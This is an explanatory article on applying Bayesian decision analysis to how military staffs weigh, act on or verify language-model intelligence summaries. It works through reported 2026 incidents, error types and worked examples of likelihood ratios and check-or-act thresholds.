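# Bayesian decision analysis for trusting and checking language-model summaries in military staffs

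## Language-model summaries in military staff work

Bayesian decision analysis is a method for choosing what to do when the facts are uncertain. The user estimates the probability of each possible state of affairs, assigns a loss to each possible mistake, and picks the action with the lowest average loss. Military staffs face this kind of choice whenever they open an intelligence summary from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage word by word. The summary reads fluently whether or not its content is right, and the staff must decide whether to act on it, set it aside, or have a person check it first.

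In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military nearly acted on a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI. The report, which had circulated within the military, placed components of a nuclear weapons program aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. According to extracts of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four described armed personnel preparing to board, and military planes were already in the air. Officials looked into the report's origins only just before the operation, and found that an analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo.

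According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst worked at Special Operations Command and gave the chatbot information on the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and returned the wrong cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. It remains unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may not matter much, since the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

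This whole account rests on one outlet's anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions, and that Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" comes from a single source. Reporters heard about this summary because it was wrong and almost had grave consequences, whereas accurate summaries don't get leaked. The case therefore shows that such an error can travel far through a military staff, but not how often that happens.

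### From raw reports to a summary

A commander's staff divides its work by function. The intelligence section (the J-2, in a US joint headquarters) is responsible for informing the commander about the adversary and the surroundings. Its work starts from questions the commander needs answered, such as whether a certain freighter is carrying prohibited cargo. Collectors then look for the answer using intercepts, satellite images, human sources and public records.

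The staff receives a pile of raw reports, many partial and some contradictory. Specialists translate, transcribe and locate them. Analysts grade them. NATO staffs use a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, so "B2" marks a usually reliable source with a probably true report. An analyst compares the graded reports and writes an assessment, and a more senior colleague reviews it. The section then combines it with other assessments and condenses them into a summary, which may be a single paragraph by the time it reaches the commander.

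Each of these steps deliberately discards material. A Good Morning America overview of military AI from spring 2026 described the underlying problem under the heading "More data than eyeballs". An LLM can help at almost any step, from translating to drafting the final text, which would appeal to a short-handed section.

The final reader sees only the finished product and has always used its form as a clue to its quality. A report in the standard format used to be fairly good evidence that several trained people had worked on it. With an LLM, one analyst can produce the same format in seconds without that work. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

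### What US forces use in 2026

Intelligence analysts were using LLMs for summaries well before the Iran war. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies had a CIA tool called Osiris. It wrote annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and let analysts ask follow-up questions. The CIA would not say at the time whether it used generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

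The tool with the widest reach in 2026 is probably GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to the platform in late August. Both are accredited for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. A staff officer can use them on a logistics report but should not paste signals intercepts into them.

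Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, is used much closer to combat. It combines intelligence from many feeds into one picture and helps users choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Summaries in Maven need more careful reading than a supply memo, because a wrong sentence about a target can kill people rather than waste an afternoon.

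Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said in August that faster AI-enabled collection and analysis let special operators carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). He also complained that adversaries' simple AI tools were eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) found in November that some early results across the services had fallen short of the hype.

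Military organisations run different systems under different safety procedures, and Schuler relays CNN's finding that they have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. President Trump told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, but human control does not solve this problem. People made every decision about the Chinese ship, relying on a false text.

### How a summary goes wrong

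An invented example helps to sort the errors. Suppose a staff suspects a freighter, the *Corvina*, of carrying prohibited cargo, and gives an LLM this note to summarise:

> A port contact reports that the *Corvina* may have loaded 14 crates of machine parts on 3 May. The *Corvalis*, at the next berth, loaded chemical drums. On 4 May a customs officer opened two of the *Corvina*'s crates and found pump housings.

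| Error | What happens | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The summary contains a claim with no basis in the note | "The *Corvina* switched off its transponder on leaving port." |
| Omission | A fact that bears on the decision disappears | The customs inspection is missing |
| Dropped qualifier | A hedge disappears and a possibility becomes a fact | "The *Corvina* loaded 14 crates." |
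| Swapped entity | A true statement attaches to the wrong ship, person or place | "The *Corvina* loaded chemical drums." |
| Wrong number | A quantity or date changes | "The *Corvina* possibly loaded 40 crates." |
| Unsupported inference | The summary contains a conclusion that the note does not bear out | "The *Corvina* is carrying parts for a weapons program." |

"Fabrication" can also mean any claim in a summary that its sources do not support. This broader sense covers every row of the table except omission, and it is the useful one for a reader who must decide whether to believe a sentence.

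People find fabrications and omissions in different ways. To catch a fabrication, a checker looks in the sources for the basis of each sentence in the summary. This works reasonably well for the transponder and the 40 crates, but it can't reveal the missing customs inspection, because no sentence in the summary points to it. To find that omission, the checker has to read the note itself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Dropped qualifiers fall somewhere in between. A hurried checker could easily approve "The *Corvina* loaded 14 crates" because every word of it appears in the note.

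Omission may already have had serious consequences. The Decoder reported that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one of them was a school. Whether a model dropped that note or a person overlooked it, the text given to the commander lacked the one fact that should have changed the decision. The Chinese ship is harder to place in the table. A chatbot that named the wrong cargo could have invented it, taken it from a record about another vessel, or drawn too strong a conclusion from an ambiguous manifest, and CNN's account is consistent with all three.

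Across the table's categories, an LLM may work with or without a supplied document. In the *Corvina* example the staff supplies the document, so a person can check the summary against it. A user can also ask a question with no document attached ("What does this company usually ship?"), and the model then answers from patterns learned in training. With no source text to compare, the checker must find evidence elsewhere, which takes longer and may fail. Many current tools combine the two approaches by searching databases and passing the results to the model. The analyst's chatbot seems to have worked this way, combining open sources with classified intercepts. Unless such a tool cites its sources line by line, it can be hard to tell which sentences come from a retrieved record and which from the model's training.

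Even a faithful summary can be false. If the port contact is lying, an accurate summary of the contact's report will repeat the lie. Whether the sources support a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions, and a check may answer only one of them. A commander about to board a ship needs to know whether the claim is true.

### Probability, loss and calibration

In Bayesian analysis, a probability is a degree of belief. The *Corvina* either has prohibited cargo aboard or does not, and there is no long series of identical cases from which to count a frequency. An officer who puts the probability at 60% is as confident that the cargo is there as that a ball drawn at random from an urn with 60 red balls and 40 white ones will be red. Two officers with different information can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same claim.

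The *prior* probability is the officer's degree of belief before a report arrives, and the *posterior* is that degree of belief after accounting for the report. For example, the officer might start at 20%, based on the ship's route and owner, and move to 60% after reading an LLM summary that reports prohibited cargo aboard. Bayes' rule determines how much the probability should change. These figures, like all the numbers for the *Corvina*, are illustrative.

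A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is. It can put deaths, diplomatic damage, wasted fuel and anything else the commander cares about on one scale. Suppose boarding the *Corvina* when its cargo is legal has a loss of 80, because it puts an innocent crew and relations with another state at risk. Failing to board when the cargo is prohibited has a loss of 20, and the right decision in either case has a loss of 0. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between the losses matters.

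The *expected loss* of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. At a posterior of 60% there is a 40% chance that the cargo is legal, so boarding has an expected loss of 0.4 × 80 = 32. Leaving the ship alone has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12. With these losses, the officer should not board the ship on this evidence, even though the officer thinks it more likely than not that the ship has prohibited cargo. Alternatively, a person could check the summary before anyone decides, at a loss of, say, 2 units in time and labour.

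The calculation is only as reliable as the 60% figure it uses. One test of such figures is *calibration*. If a staff is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. Checking this requires many judgements, so nobody can do it from one ship. Calibration is also not enough on its own. If a fifth of all suspect freighters carry prohibited cargo, an officer who answers "20%" for every freighter is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the staff tell which ones carry it.

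Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration on particular subjects. Suppose LLM summaries contain 100 claims, each given a probability of 80%, and 80 prove true. The record looks perfectly calibrated overall. But if 48 of the 50 claims about port calls are right and only 32 of the 50 about cargoes are, a staff that relies on the overall record will trust claims about cargo far too much.

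### Four answers to one question

A staff cannot tell by looking which summaries are wrong, so it needs another way to decide which to act on, which to set aside and which to check. In the Bayesian approach, the staff does for each important claim what the officer did for the *Corvina*. It estimates the probability that the claim is true, compares the expected losses, and checks the claim when doing so is likely to prevent more loss than it causes. This directs scarce checkers to the claims where a mistake would do the most harm. But the method is demanding for a tired officer working at night, who has to estimate a probability and a set of losses and defend both.

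Fixed rules are much less demanding. A command can order that a person verify every AI-generated claim before anyone acts on it, or it can accept some errors in exchange for speed, which the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 repeatedly favours. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, takes a position close to the strict rule. He told the *Los Angeles Times*, in remarks carried by The Decoder, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The strict rule is easy to teach and audit. Applied to the Chinese ship in time, it would presumably have stopped the operation before any aircraft took off.

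Another statistical approach limits errors without modelling them. The staff sets a maximum error rate, such as 5% of the claims it accepts, and a procedure tightens or loosens the standard for acceptance as past claims prove true or false. The staff does not need to know why the LLM errs or how probable an error is in a particular case. However, the guarantee applies to a collection of claims, so it may not reassure a commander concerned with a single ship.

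The remaining answer is to rely on training and the design of the work, with little trust in formulas of any kind. On this view, the danger comes mostly from how people behave around machines, especially from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Possible remedies are having officers form their own view before they read the summary, or keeping the raw reports one click away.

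These answers overlap in practice, and a sensible headquarters would probably borrow from several of them. They differ most on how much a track record is worth. The Bayesian officer estimates roughly how often summaries like this one are wrong, using earlier summaries that the staff now knows to be right or wrong. Most of those will concern routine matters, because staffs mostly handle routine matters. A chatbot might have read a thousand ordinary manifests correctly before anyone asked it about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, and it is far from obvious how much those thousand should count toward trusting its answer.

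## How far an uncertain report should change a belief

A track record helps the officer estimate how often a summary contains a given claim when the claim is true, and how often it contains the claim when the claim is false. Bayes' rule turns those two numbers into a change of belief, but it only works if the officer identifies the evidence precisely. For the *Corvina*, the evidence is only a sentence alleging prohibited cargo, which a language model can produce whether or not the cargo exists.

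Let C stand for the cargo being aboard and S for the summary containing the allegation. The probability that C and S both hold is P(C) × P(S | C), where the upright bar means "given". It is equally P(S) × P(C | S). Setting the two expressions equal gives P(C | S) = P(C) × P(S | C) / P(S). The same steps work for "not C", and dividing one result by the other gets rid of P(S), which is awkward to estimate directly:

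> P(C | S) / P(not C | S) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | not C)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true as if it is false. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. The officer who went from 20% to 60% after reading a summary therefore treated the allegation as six times as probable with the cargo aboard as without it.

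### The *Corvina* with a low prior

The 20% came from the ship's suspicious route and owner. Suppose instead that neither was suspicious, and that only 1% of freighters like the *Corvina* carry prohibited cargo. The summary will contain the allegation with probability 0.90 if the cargo is there and 0.02 if it is not. (These figures and the other *Corvina* figures below are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 45:99, and the posterior probability is 31%.

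Many people find this probability surprisingly low, but counting ships makes it clearer. Out of 10,000 such freighters, 100 carry the cargo, and the summaries for 90 of those include the allegation. The other 9,900 don't carry it, but the summaries for 2% of them, or 198, include the same allegation. The officer is looking at one of the 288 ships with that allegation, of which 90, or about 31%, carry the cargo.

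On an unfamiliar topic the model may write false allegations more often. If the 0.02 becomes 0.10, the likelihood ratio falls to 9 and the posterior to 8%. The text in front of the officer could be identical in both cases. (Whether a staff can know which of the two numbers applies is a much harder problem than the arithmetic.)

When the prior is low, false allegations affect the posterior far more than misses do. If the model never missed prohibited cargo, the 0.90 would become 1.00, but the posterior would rise only from 31% to 34%. Halving the rate of false allegations to 0.01 would raise it to 48%. The prior matters just as much. An officer who starts with a 20% prior and reads the same summary should end with a posterior of 92%, or 69% on the unfamiliar topic.

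Combining the two conditional probabilities into one error rate can mislead a commander. In this example the summary is wrong about the cargo for about 2% of ships, so somebody could fairly call it "98% accurate". A commander who hears that figure will probably take an allegation to be 98% likely to be true, when the probability is actually 31%. A program that never alleged prohibited cargo would be wrong for only 1% of ships, so it would be more accurate than the model but useless.

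### When the summary is silent

A missing allegation is also evidence. If the cargo is aboard, the summary does not mention it with probability 0.10, and if it is not aboard, with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is about 0.1. If the summary does not mention the cargo, an officer's probability that it is aboard therefore falls from 1% to 0.1%, or from 20% to 2.5%, depending on where the officer started.

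That big drop depends on the model reliably reporting such cargo. If the model reports only half of the cases on some topic, silence lowers the suspicious officer's estimate only from 20% to 11%. If the underlying documents never dealt with the cargo, silence is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's estimate. Officers usually can't tell from the summary alone which situation they are in, so they need to know what documents the model was given and what it was asked to look for. Courts have a similar difficulty. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, a 1982 study of how to weigh testimony, Schum and Martin found that a witness's silence can justify a bigger change of opinion than a specific statement would, or no change at all, depending on what else is known about the witness.

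### A chain of unreliable links

The officer usually learns about the cargo indirectly. A source observes an event, somebody writes a document about it, a model summarizes the document, and the officer reads the summary. A true claim can be lost or a false one added at any step.

Combining such steps is known as *cascaded inference*. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a US Army study, gives a formula for it that draws on a 1971 paper by David Schum and Wesley DuCharme. Let D stand for the port contact's note containing the allegation, and S, as before, for the summary containing it. Then:

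> P(S | C) = P(S | D) × P(D | C) + P(S | not D) × P(not D | C)

The summary can contain the allegation because the note contained it and the model kept it, or because the note did not contain it and the model added it. The same formula with "not C" in place of C gives the probability of a false allegation.

Suppose the note contains an allegation of prohibited cargo with probability 0.92 when the cargo is there and 0.01 when it is not. The model's summary includes an allegation with probability 0.98 when the note contains one and 0.01 when it does not. For a guilty ship, the formula gives the probability of an allegation in the summary as 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.08, or about 0.90. For an innocent ship, it gives 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. These match the numbers in the original example. About half of the false allegations come from the port contact and half from the model.

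Even a perfect summary would leave a lot of doubt. If the model never dropped or invented anything, the officer would be in the same position as someone reading the note itself, with a likelihood ratio of 92 and a posterior of 48%. Slightly more than half of the allegations would still be false, even though every one of them matched its source. Comparing the summary with the note cannot raise the posterior above 48%, so the officer would need evidence about the ship to go higher.

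The posterior falls further, to about 24%, if the commander hears about the summary only from a watch officer who misreads one summary in a hundred, in either direction. In general, each link shrinks the gap between the probability of the allegation for a guilty ship and for an innocent one. Here the note has a gap of 0.92 − 0.01 = 0.91, and the model multiplies it by 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, which leaves 0.88. A link that produced the allegation equally often in both cases would multiply the gap by zero, and the report would then be no evidence of guilt, however accurate the earlier links were.

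Schum and Martin point out that the rarer an event is, the more credible its reporter must be for the report to carry the same weight. The allegation might instead rest on a photograph of crate markings that turns up for 9.2% of guilty ships and 0.1% of innocent ones, which still gives a likelihood ratio of 92. After the same model has summarised the file, the ratio is only about 9, because the model's 1% of invented allegations far outnumber the misleading photographs. I expect this to matter a lot for claims like nuclear components on a freighter, which almost no genuine document contains.

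The formula assumes that, given what the note contains, the model's mistakes don't depend on whether the cargo is there. Schum and Martin's general version drops that assumption because a witness's willingness to testify can depend on the facts in dispute. They also cover hearsay, where one must ask whether the absent person saw the event, whether that person reported anything, and whether the witness attributed to them something they didn't say. A summary that attributes an invented claim to "a port contact" makes this last error.

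### The Minab strike

In late February 2026 a missile hit a school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The error seems to have entered near the start of such a chain. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* puts the dead at 175, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. The building was once part of a neighbouring Iranian base. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

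An analyst noticed it in 2019. But The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst flagged it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery they used was reportedly seven years old.

AI's part in this is much less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Defense One disputes this, reporting that Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more like an interface that helps the other parts of Maven run together. Neither account establishes that any model proposed the school as a target or summarised the analyst's note. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting step, which checks the intelligence behind a target.

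If the published account is right, the note got lost between databases, and even a flawless summary of the target database would have described a naval facility. The record was wrong for years before the war, and several unhurried reviews did not correct it, though Defense One may be right to blame speed, arguing that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Someone who approves a target using the same stale record has no new evidence about the building.

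### Letters and numbers for reliability

Intelligence staffs have marked doubtful reports since the 1940s with the Admiralty code, the pair of ratings behind labels such as "B2". In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report was to be true if it carried only one of the two ratings. The table gives their average answers.

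| Source reliability | Average | Information credibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | none | 6: cannot be judged | none |

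The captains' answers varied widely, although the averages look orderly. When Samet gave them both ratings together, the highest and lowest answers for the same pair of ratings were on average 45 percentage points apart. The number rating the report also affected their answers much more than the letter rating the source. The captains gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) only 38%.

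Army doctrine told officers to judge the two ratings independently. Only 10 of the 37 captains did so, and the rest expected a good letter to go with a good number. In an earlier Army exercise that Samet describes, 74% of all ratings were B2, which suggests that many officers entered ratings as a formality. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rate information that carried these codes. When the letter and the number conflicted, the analysts gave more weight to the letter when judging how trustworthy the information was, but not when judging how accurate it was.

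For a Bayesian, the code's failure to supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs is a deeper problem than inconsistent readers. The letter describes how often a source's reports have turned out true. This is a single rate, but the rule needs both the probability of the report if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. The number describes how probable the claim is given everything else known, so it is closer to a posterior than to a likelihood ratio. An officer who combines it with a prior based on the same background information counts that information twice. The code also doesn't account for the program that condensed the report, so a report can keep its B2 rating after a model has dropped the word "may".

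People also make mistakes when the reliability figures are clear. Johnson showed 22 newly trained Army image interpreters pairs of urns with opposite mixes of red and blue balls. An agent who told the truth a known share of the time reported what had been drawn from one urn, and the interpreters gave odds on which urn it was. Of the 21 interpreters whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they worked out the odds from the reported balls and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability.

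Multiplying the odds by the source's reliability can give badly wrong answers. Suppose one urn has 95 red balls and 5 blue, the other has the reverse, and an agent who is truthful 60% of the time reports a red ball. Multiplying gives 19 × 0.6, or about 11 to 1 for the mostly red urn. The cascaded formula gives 0.59 to 0.41, or about 1.4 to 1. Johnson's interpreters were generally too cautious with reliable agents and too confident with the least reliable one. An officer who takes a summary at face value and then knocks off 10% "because it's AI" is using much the same method, although a headquarters is very different from an urn experiment.

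### The CIA's trials

In the summer of 1967 the CIA tested whether analysts could work with likelihood ratios directly. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a replay of the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The replay started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Each piece of evidence was given a ratio for how much more probable it was if missiles were coming than if they were not. These ratios were then used to update the odds by Bayes' rule. By mid-September 1962 the odds were 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

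The method was attractive because people seem to be better at judging single items than at combining them. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick cites, subjects judged a series of events bearing on whether war was imminent. When they stated odds of 2 to 1 for war, their own likelihood ratios for each event typically implied odds of 19 to 1.

For a report that might have no basis, Zlotnick raised the likelihood ratio to the power of a reliability rating between 0 and 1. A Cuban's reported boast about September, with a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, thus counted for about 1.2. But the rating could reflect what the analyst already believed. More than 200 agent and refugee reports had alleged missiles in Cuba by 1962, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thought the missiles implausible would naturally rate the next refugee as unreliable, and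 the report would then have little or no effect on the estimate. Zlotnick therefore stopped rating the truth of such reports and asked how much more likely they were to appear if the missiles were coming than if they were not. The same question is the right one to ask about a model's summary.

The result is encouraging but weak. The analysts assigned their ratios five years after the missiles turned up, and hindsight is hard to avoid. There were also few separate pieces of evidence, so the starting odds, which were largely intuitive, strongly influenced the final ones.

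A live trial followed in September 1969, when some officials feared a Soviet attack on China. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, reports that six CIA analysts began with probabilities of an attack between 20% and 85%. Each week they gave both a direct estimate and the conditional probabilities needed to calculate a Bayesian one. No attack came, and for five of the six the Bayesian estimate had always been lower, and so more accurate. This single case is weak evidence for the Bayesian method, since any method that leaned towards peace would have done better. Fisk valued the trial more for its record of how each analyst weighed the evidence. It showed, for example, that one analyst saw the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another saw it as a strong sign against war.

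*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1972) is mostly about the method's difficulties. Evidence goes out of date, so somebody has to keep revisiting old likelihood ratios. Nobody did this for the imagery of Minab. Broad hypotheses are also a problem. "No prohibited cargo" covers both a hold full of rice and a hold full of pumps that look like weapons parts, and a false allegation is presumably much more probable if the hold contains pumps. Once the officer learns that the *Corvina* is carrying machinery, the 0.02 may no longer apply. Zlotnick pointed out that conventional analysis has the same difficulties but leaves them unstated.

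Language models have revived interest in the approach. Caballero and Jenkins (2024) argue in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that coupling the models with Bayesian reasoning and decision theory could significantly improve national security decisions. They also warn that even if a model only writes summaries, invented content could be catastrophic if senior leaders rely on those summaries in a war. A model could plausibly do some of the tedious work that burdened the CIA's analysts, such as sorting reports into separate events. Letting the model that wrote a summary also supply the likelihood ratio for it is riskier, because a misreading of the source could then distort both.

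### When two reports count as one

An officer who doubts a summary may ask for another. The officer can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the summaries are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the cargo was aboard, one allegation would make the other no more probable. Two summaries of the same note almost never meet that condition. If they did, two allegations with likelihood ratios of 45 each would have a combined ratio of 2,025, raising the probability that the cargo is aboard the *Corvina* from 1% to 95%.

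The correct likelihood ratio for the second summary is conditional on the first. Suppose the officer runs the same model on the same note again. The model repeats its first allegation with probability 0.99 if the allegation was true and 0.90 if it was false, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there. The likelihood ratio for the second allegation is then 1.1.

| Source of the second allegation | Illustrative posterior |
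|---|---|
| No second allegation | 31% |
| Same model, same note | 33% |
| Different model with independent errors, same note | 48% |
| Independent source, with its own note and separate summary | 95% |

Using a different model helps catch inventions, but no number of models can raise the probability above the 48% that the port contact's note supports. Even 48% is probably too high, because models trained on overlapping text are likely to share some mistakes. Only the independent source adds new information about the ship.

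If a rerun leaves out the allegation, however, the same figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.10, and the posterior drops from 31% to about 4%. Rerunning a model can therefore expose an unstable claim with little effort, but it is a poor way to confirm one.

Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out adjusted likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources that confirm or contradict one another. Zlotnick's 1967 trial used a cruder rule that treated several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence and let their number affect only the reliability rating. A staff could follow that rule without algebra, provided it can trace each report to its origin. Summaries make that tracing harder when they leave out who first made a claim.

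Without such a rule, people tend to count the same evidence twice. Schum and Martin had 20 people weigh the evidence in a contrived court case that included four pairs of witnesses who said the same thing. When participants judged each testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness roughly the same weight as the first. When they estimated the separate probabilities behind each testimony and a formula combined them, the second witness's weight fell sharply, in one pair to around a fifth of the first's. The participants evidently understood that the second witness added little, but their answers reflected this only when someone asked about it directly.

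## When to act on a summary, set it aside or check it

An officer who has worked out how probable the cargo is still has to decide what to do about the ship. Suppose the commander revises the earlier losses for the *Corvina*, putting the boarding of a harmless ship at 100 and a missed shipment at 60. (These losses and all the other *Corvina* figures below are illustrative.)

| | Cargo aboard | No cargo aboard |
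|---|---|---|
| Board the ship | 0 | 100 |
| Leave it alone | 60 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the cargo is aboard. Boarding has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), and leaving the ship alone has one of 60 × p. Boarding is the better choice when 100 × (1 − p) < 60 × p, which rearranges to p > 100 / 160, or 62.5%. In general, a staff with only these two options should act when:

> p > L(wrong action) / [L(wrong action) + L(missed threat)]

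The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. It would be 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, but it is higher here because boarding a harmless ship is the worse mistake.

For a freighter with a 1% prior, an allegation in the summary raised the probability to 31.25%. Boarding the ship then has an expected loss of 68.75, compared with 18.75 for leaving it alone, so the officer should not board. This decision is uncomfortable because almost a third of such ships do carry the cargo.

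The zeros in the table are a simplification. *The threshold model revisited*, an article on medical decisions, sets out the same comparison with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. Boarding a guilty ship could well carry a loss too, because its crew might shoot. If that loss were 10, boarding the ship would save 50 rather than 60, and the threshold would rise to 100 / 150, or 67%.

### Adding a check

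Now suppose that a person can check the allegation, that checking adds a loss of 2, and that the check always establishes whether the cargo is aboard. (Real checks are less reliable.) The staff then boards the ship only if the cargo is aboard, so its total loss is 2 whatever the value of p.

Checking is better than leaving the ship alone when 2 < 60 × p, or p is above 3.3%. It is better than boarding straight away when 2 < 100 × (1 − p), or p is below 98%. The staff should therefore set the report aside below 3.3%, act on it unchecked above 98%, and check it in between. The 62.5% threshold matters only if nobody is available to check it.

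The next table applies this rule to probabilities that the officer might hold after reading various reports about the *Corvina*.

| What the officer knows | p | Board | Leave alone | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% prior, no report yet | 1% | 99.0 | 0.6 | 2 | Set aside |
| 20% prior, summary silent | 2.5% | 97.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Set aside |
| 1% prior, allegation on an unfamiliar topic | 8% | 91.7 | 5.0 | 2 | Check |
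| 1% prior, allegation on a familiar topic | 31% | 68.8 | 18.8 | 2 | Check |
| 20% prior, allegation on a familiar topic | 92% | 8.2 | 55.1 | 2 | Check |
| 1% prior, allegations from two independent sources | 95% | 4.7 | 57.2 | 2 | Check |
| 20% prior, allegations from two independent sources | 99.8% | 0.2 | 59.9 | 2 | Act |

I find the sixth row the most surprising. Two independent sources agree and the officer is 95% sure, but the staff should still check, because checking loses 2 units while a 5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 5. For a decision as grave as boarding, the result is close to a rule of checking everything. The officer also doesn't need a very precise probability, since any value from 4% to 97% leads to a check.

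The check in this example has to be about the ship. Comparing the summary with the port contact's note might save the staff a more expensive check later, but it can't change the decision by itself, because even a match leaves the probability at 48%, too low for boarding. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if their results are likely to influence what the doctor does.

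### How the stakes and the cost of checking move the band

If a perfect check costs c, the staff should check when p lies between these two limits:

> c / L(missed threat) < p < 1 − c / L(wrong action)

The band narrows as checks become more expensive.

| Cost of a check | Set aside below | Act unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 98% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 90% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 80% |
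| 37.5 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

If checking carries a loss of 20, the officer with a 31% probability should no longer check, because leaving the ship alone has an expected loss of only 18.75. At 37.5, the band of probabilities that justify checking disappears, and the staff returns to the original action threshold. No check on the *Corvina* can be worth more than 37.5, because that is the largest expected loss the staff could face if it chose the better of the two unchecked actions.

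Doubling both losses has the same effect on the band as halving the cost of a check, while changing only one loss moves only one edge. Suppose the allegation concerns nuclear components, and the commander raises the loss from a missed shipment from 60 to 600. The lower edge falls from 3.3% to 0.33% and the upper edge stays at 98%, so even a ship with a 1% prior and no report against it is now worth checking.

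This matters because alarming claims create pressure to act. If no check were available, the higher loss would lower the action threshold from 62.5% to 100 / 700, or 14%, and the officer with a 31% probability should board. When a check is available, the same officer should check. A more alarming allegation is a reason to check at a lower probability, but it doesn't make boarding without a check any safer.

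Some headquarters may be unable to say how much loss a check must prevent to be worth making, but know that they have people for only twenty checks a night. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats a limit like this as a separate problem from a fixed penalty per check. A staff could raise the minimum loss a check must prevent until only about twenty claims a night fall inside the band. The checkers would then spend their time on the claims where a check prevents the most loss.

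### From character recognition to medicine

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace the three-way choice to C. K. Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. A machine reading a smudged letter can guess, or it can *reject* the letter and leave it to a slower, more reliable method. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting and the general relation between such a machine's error and rejection rates.

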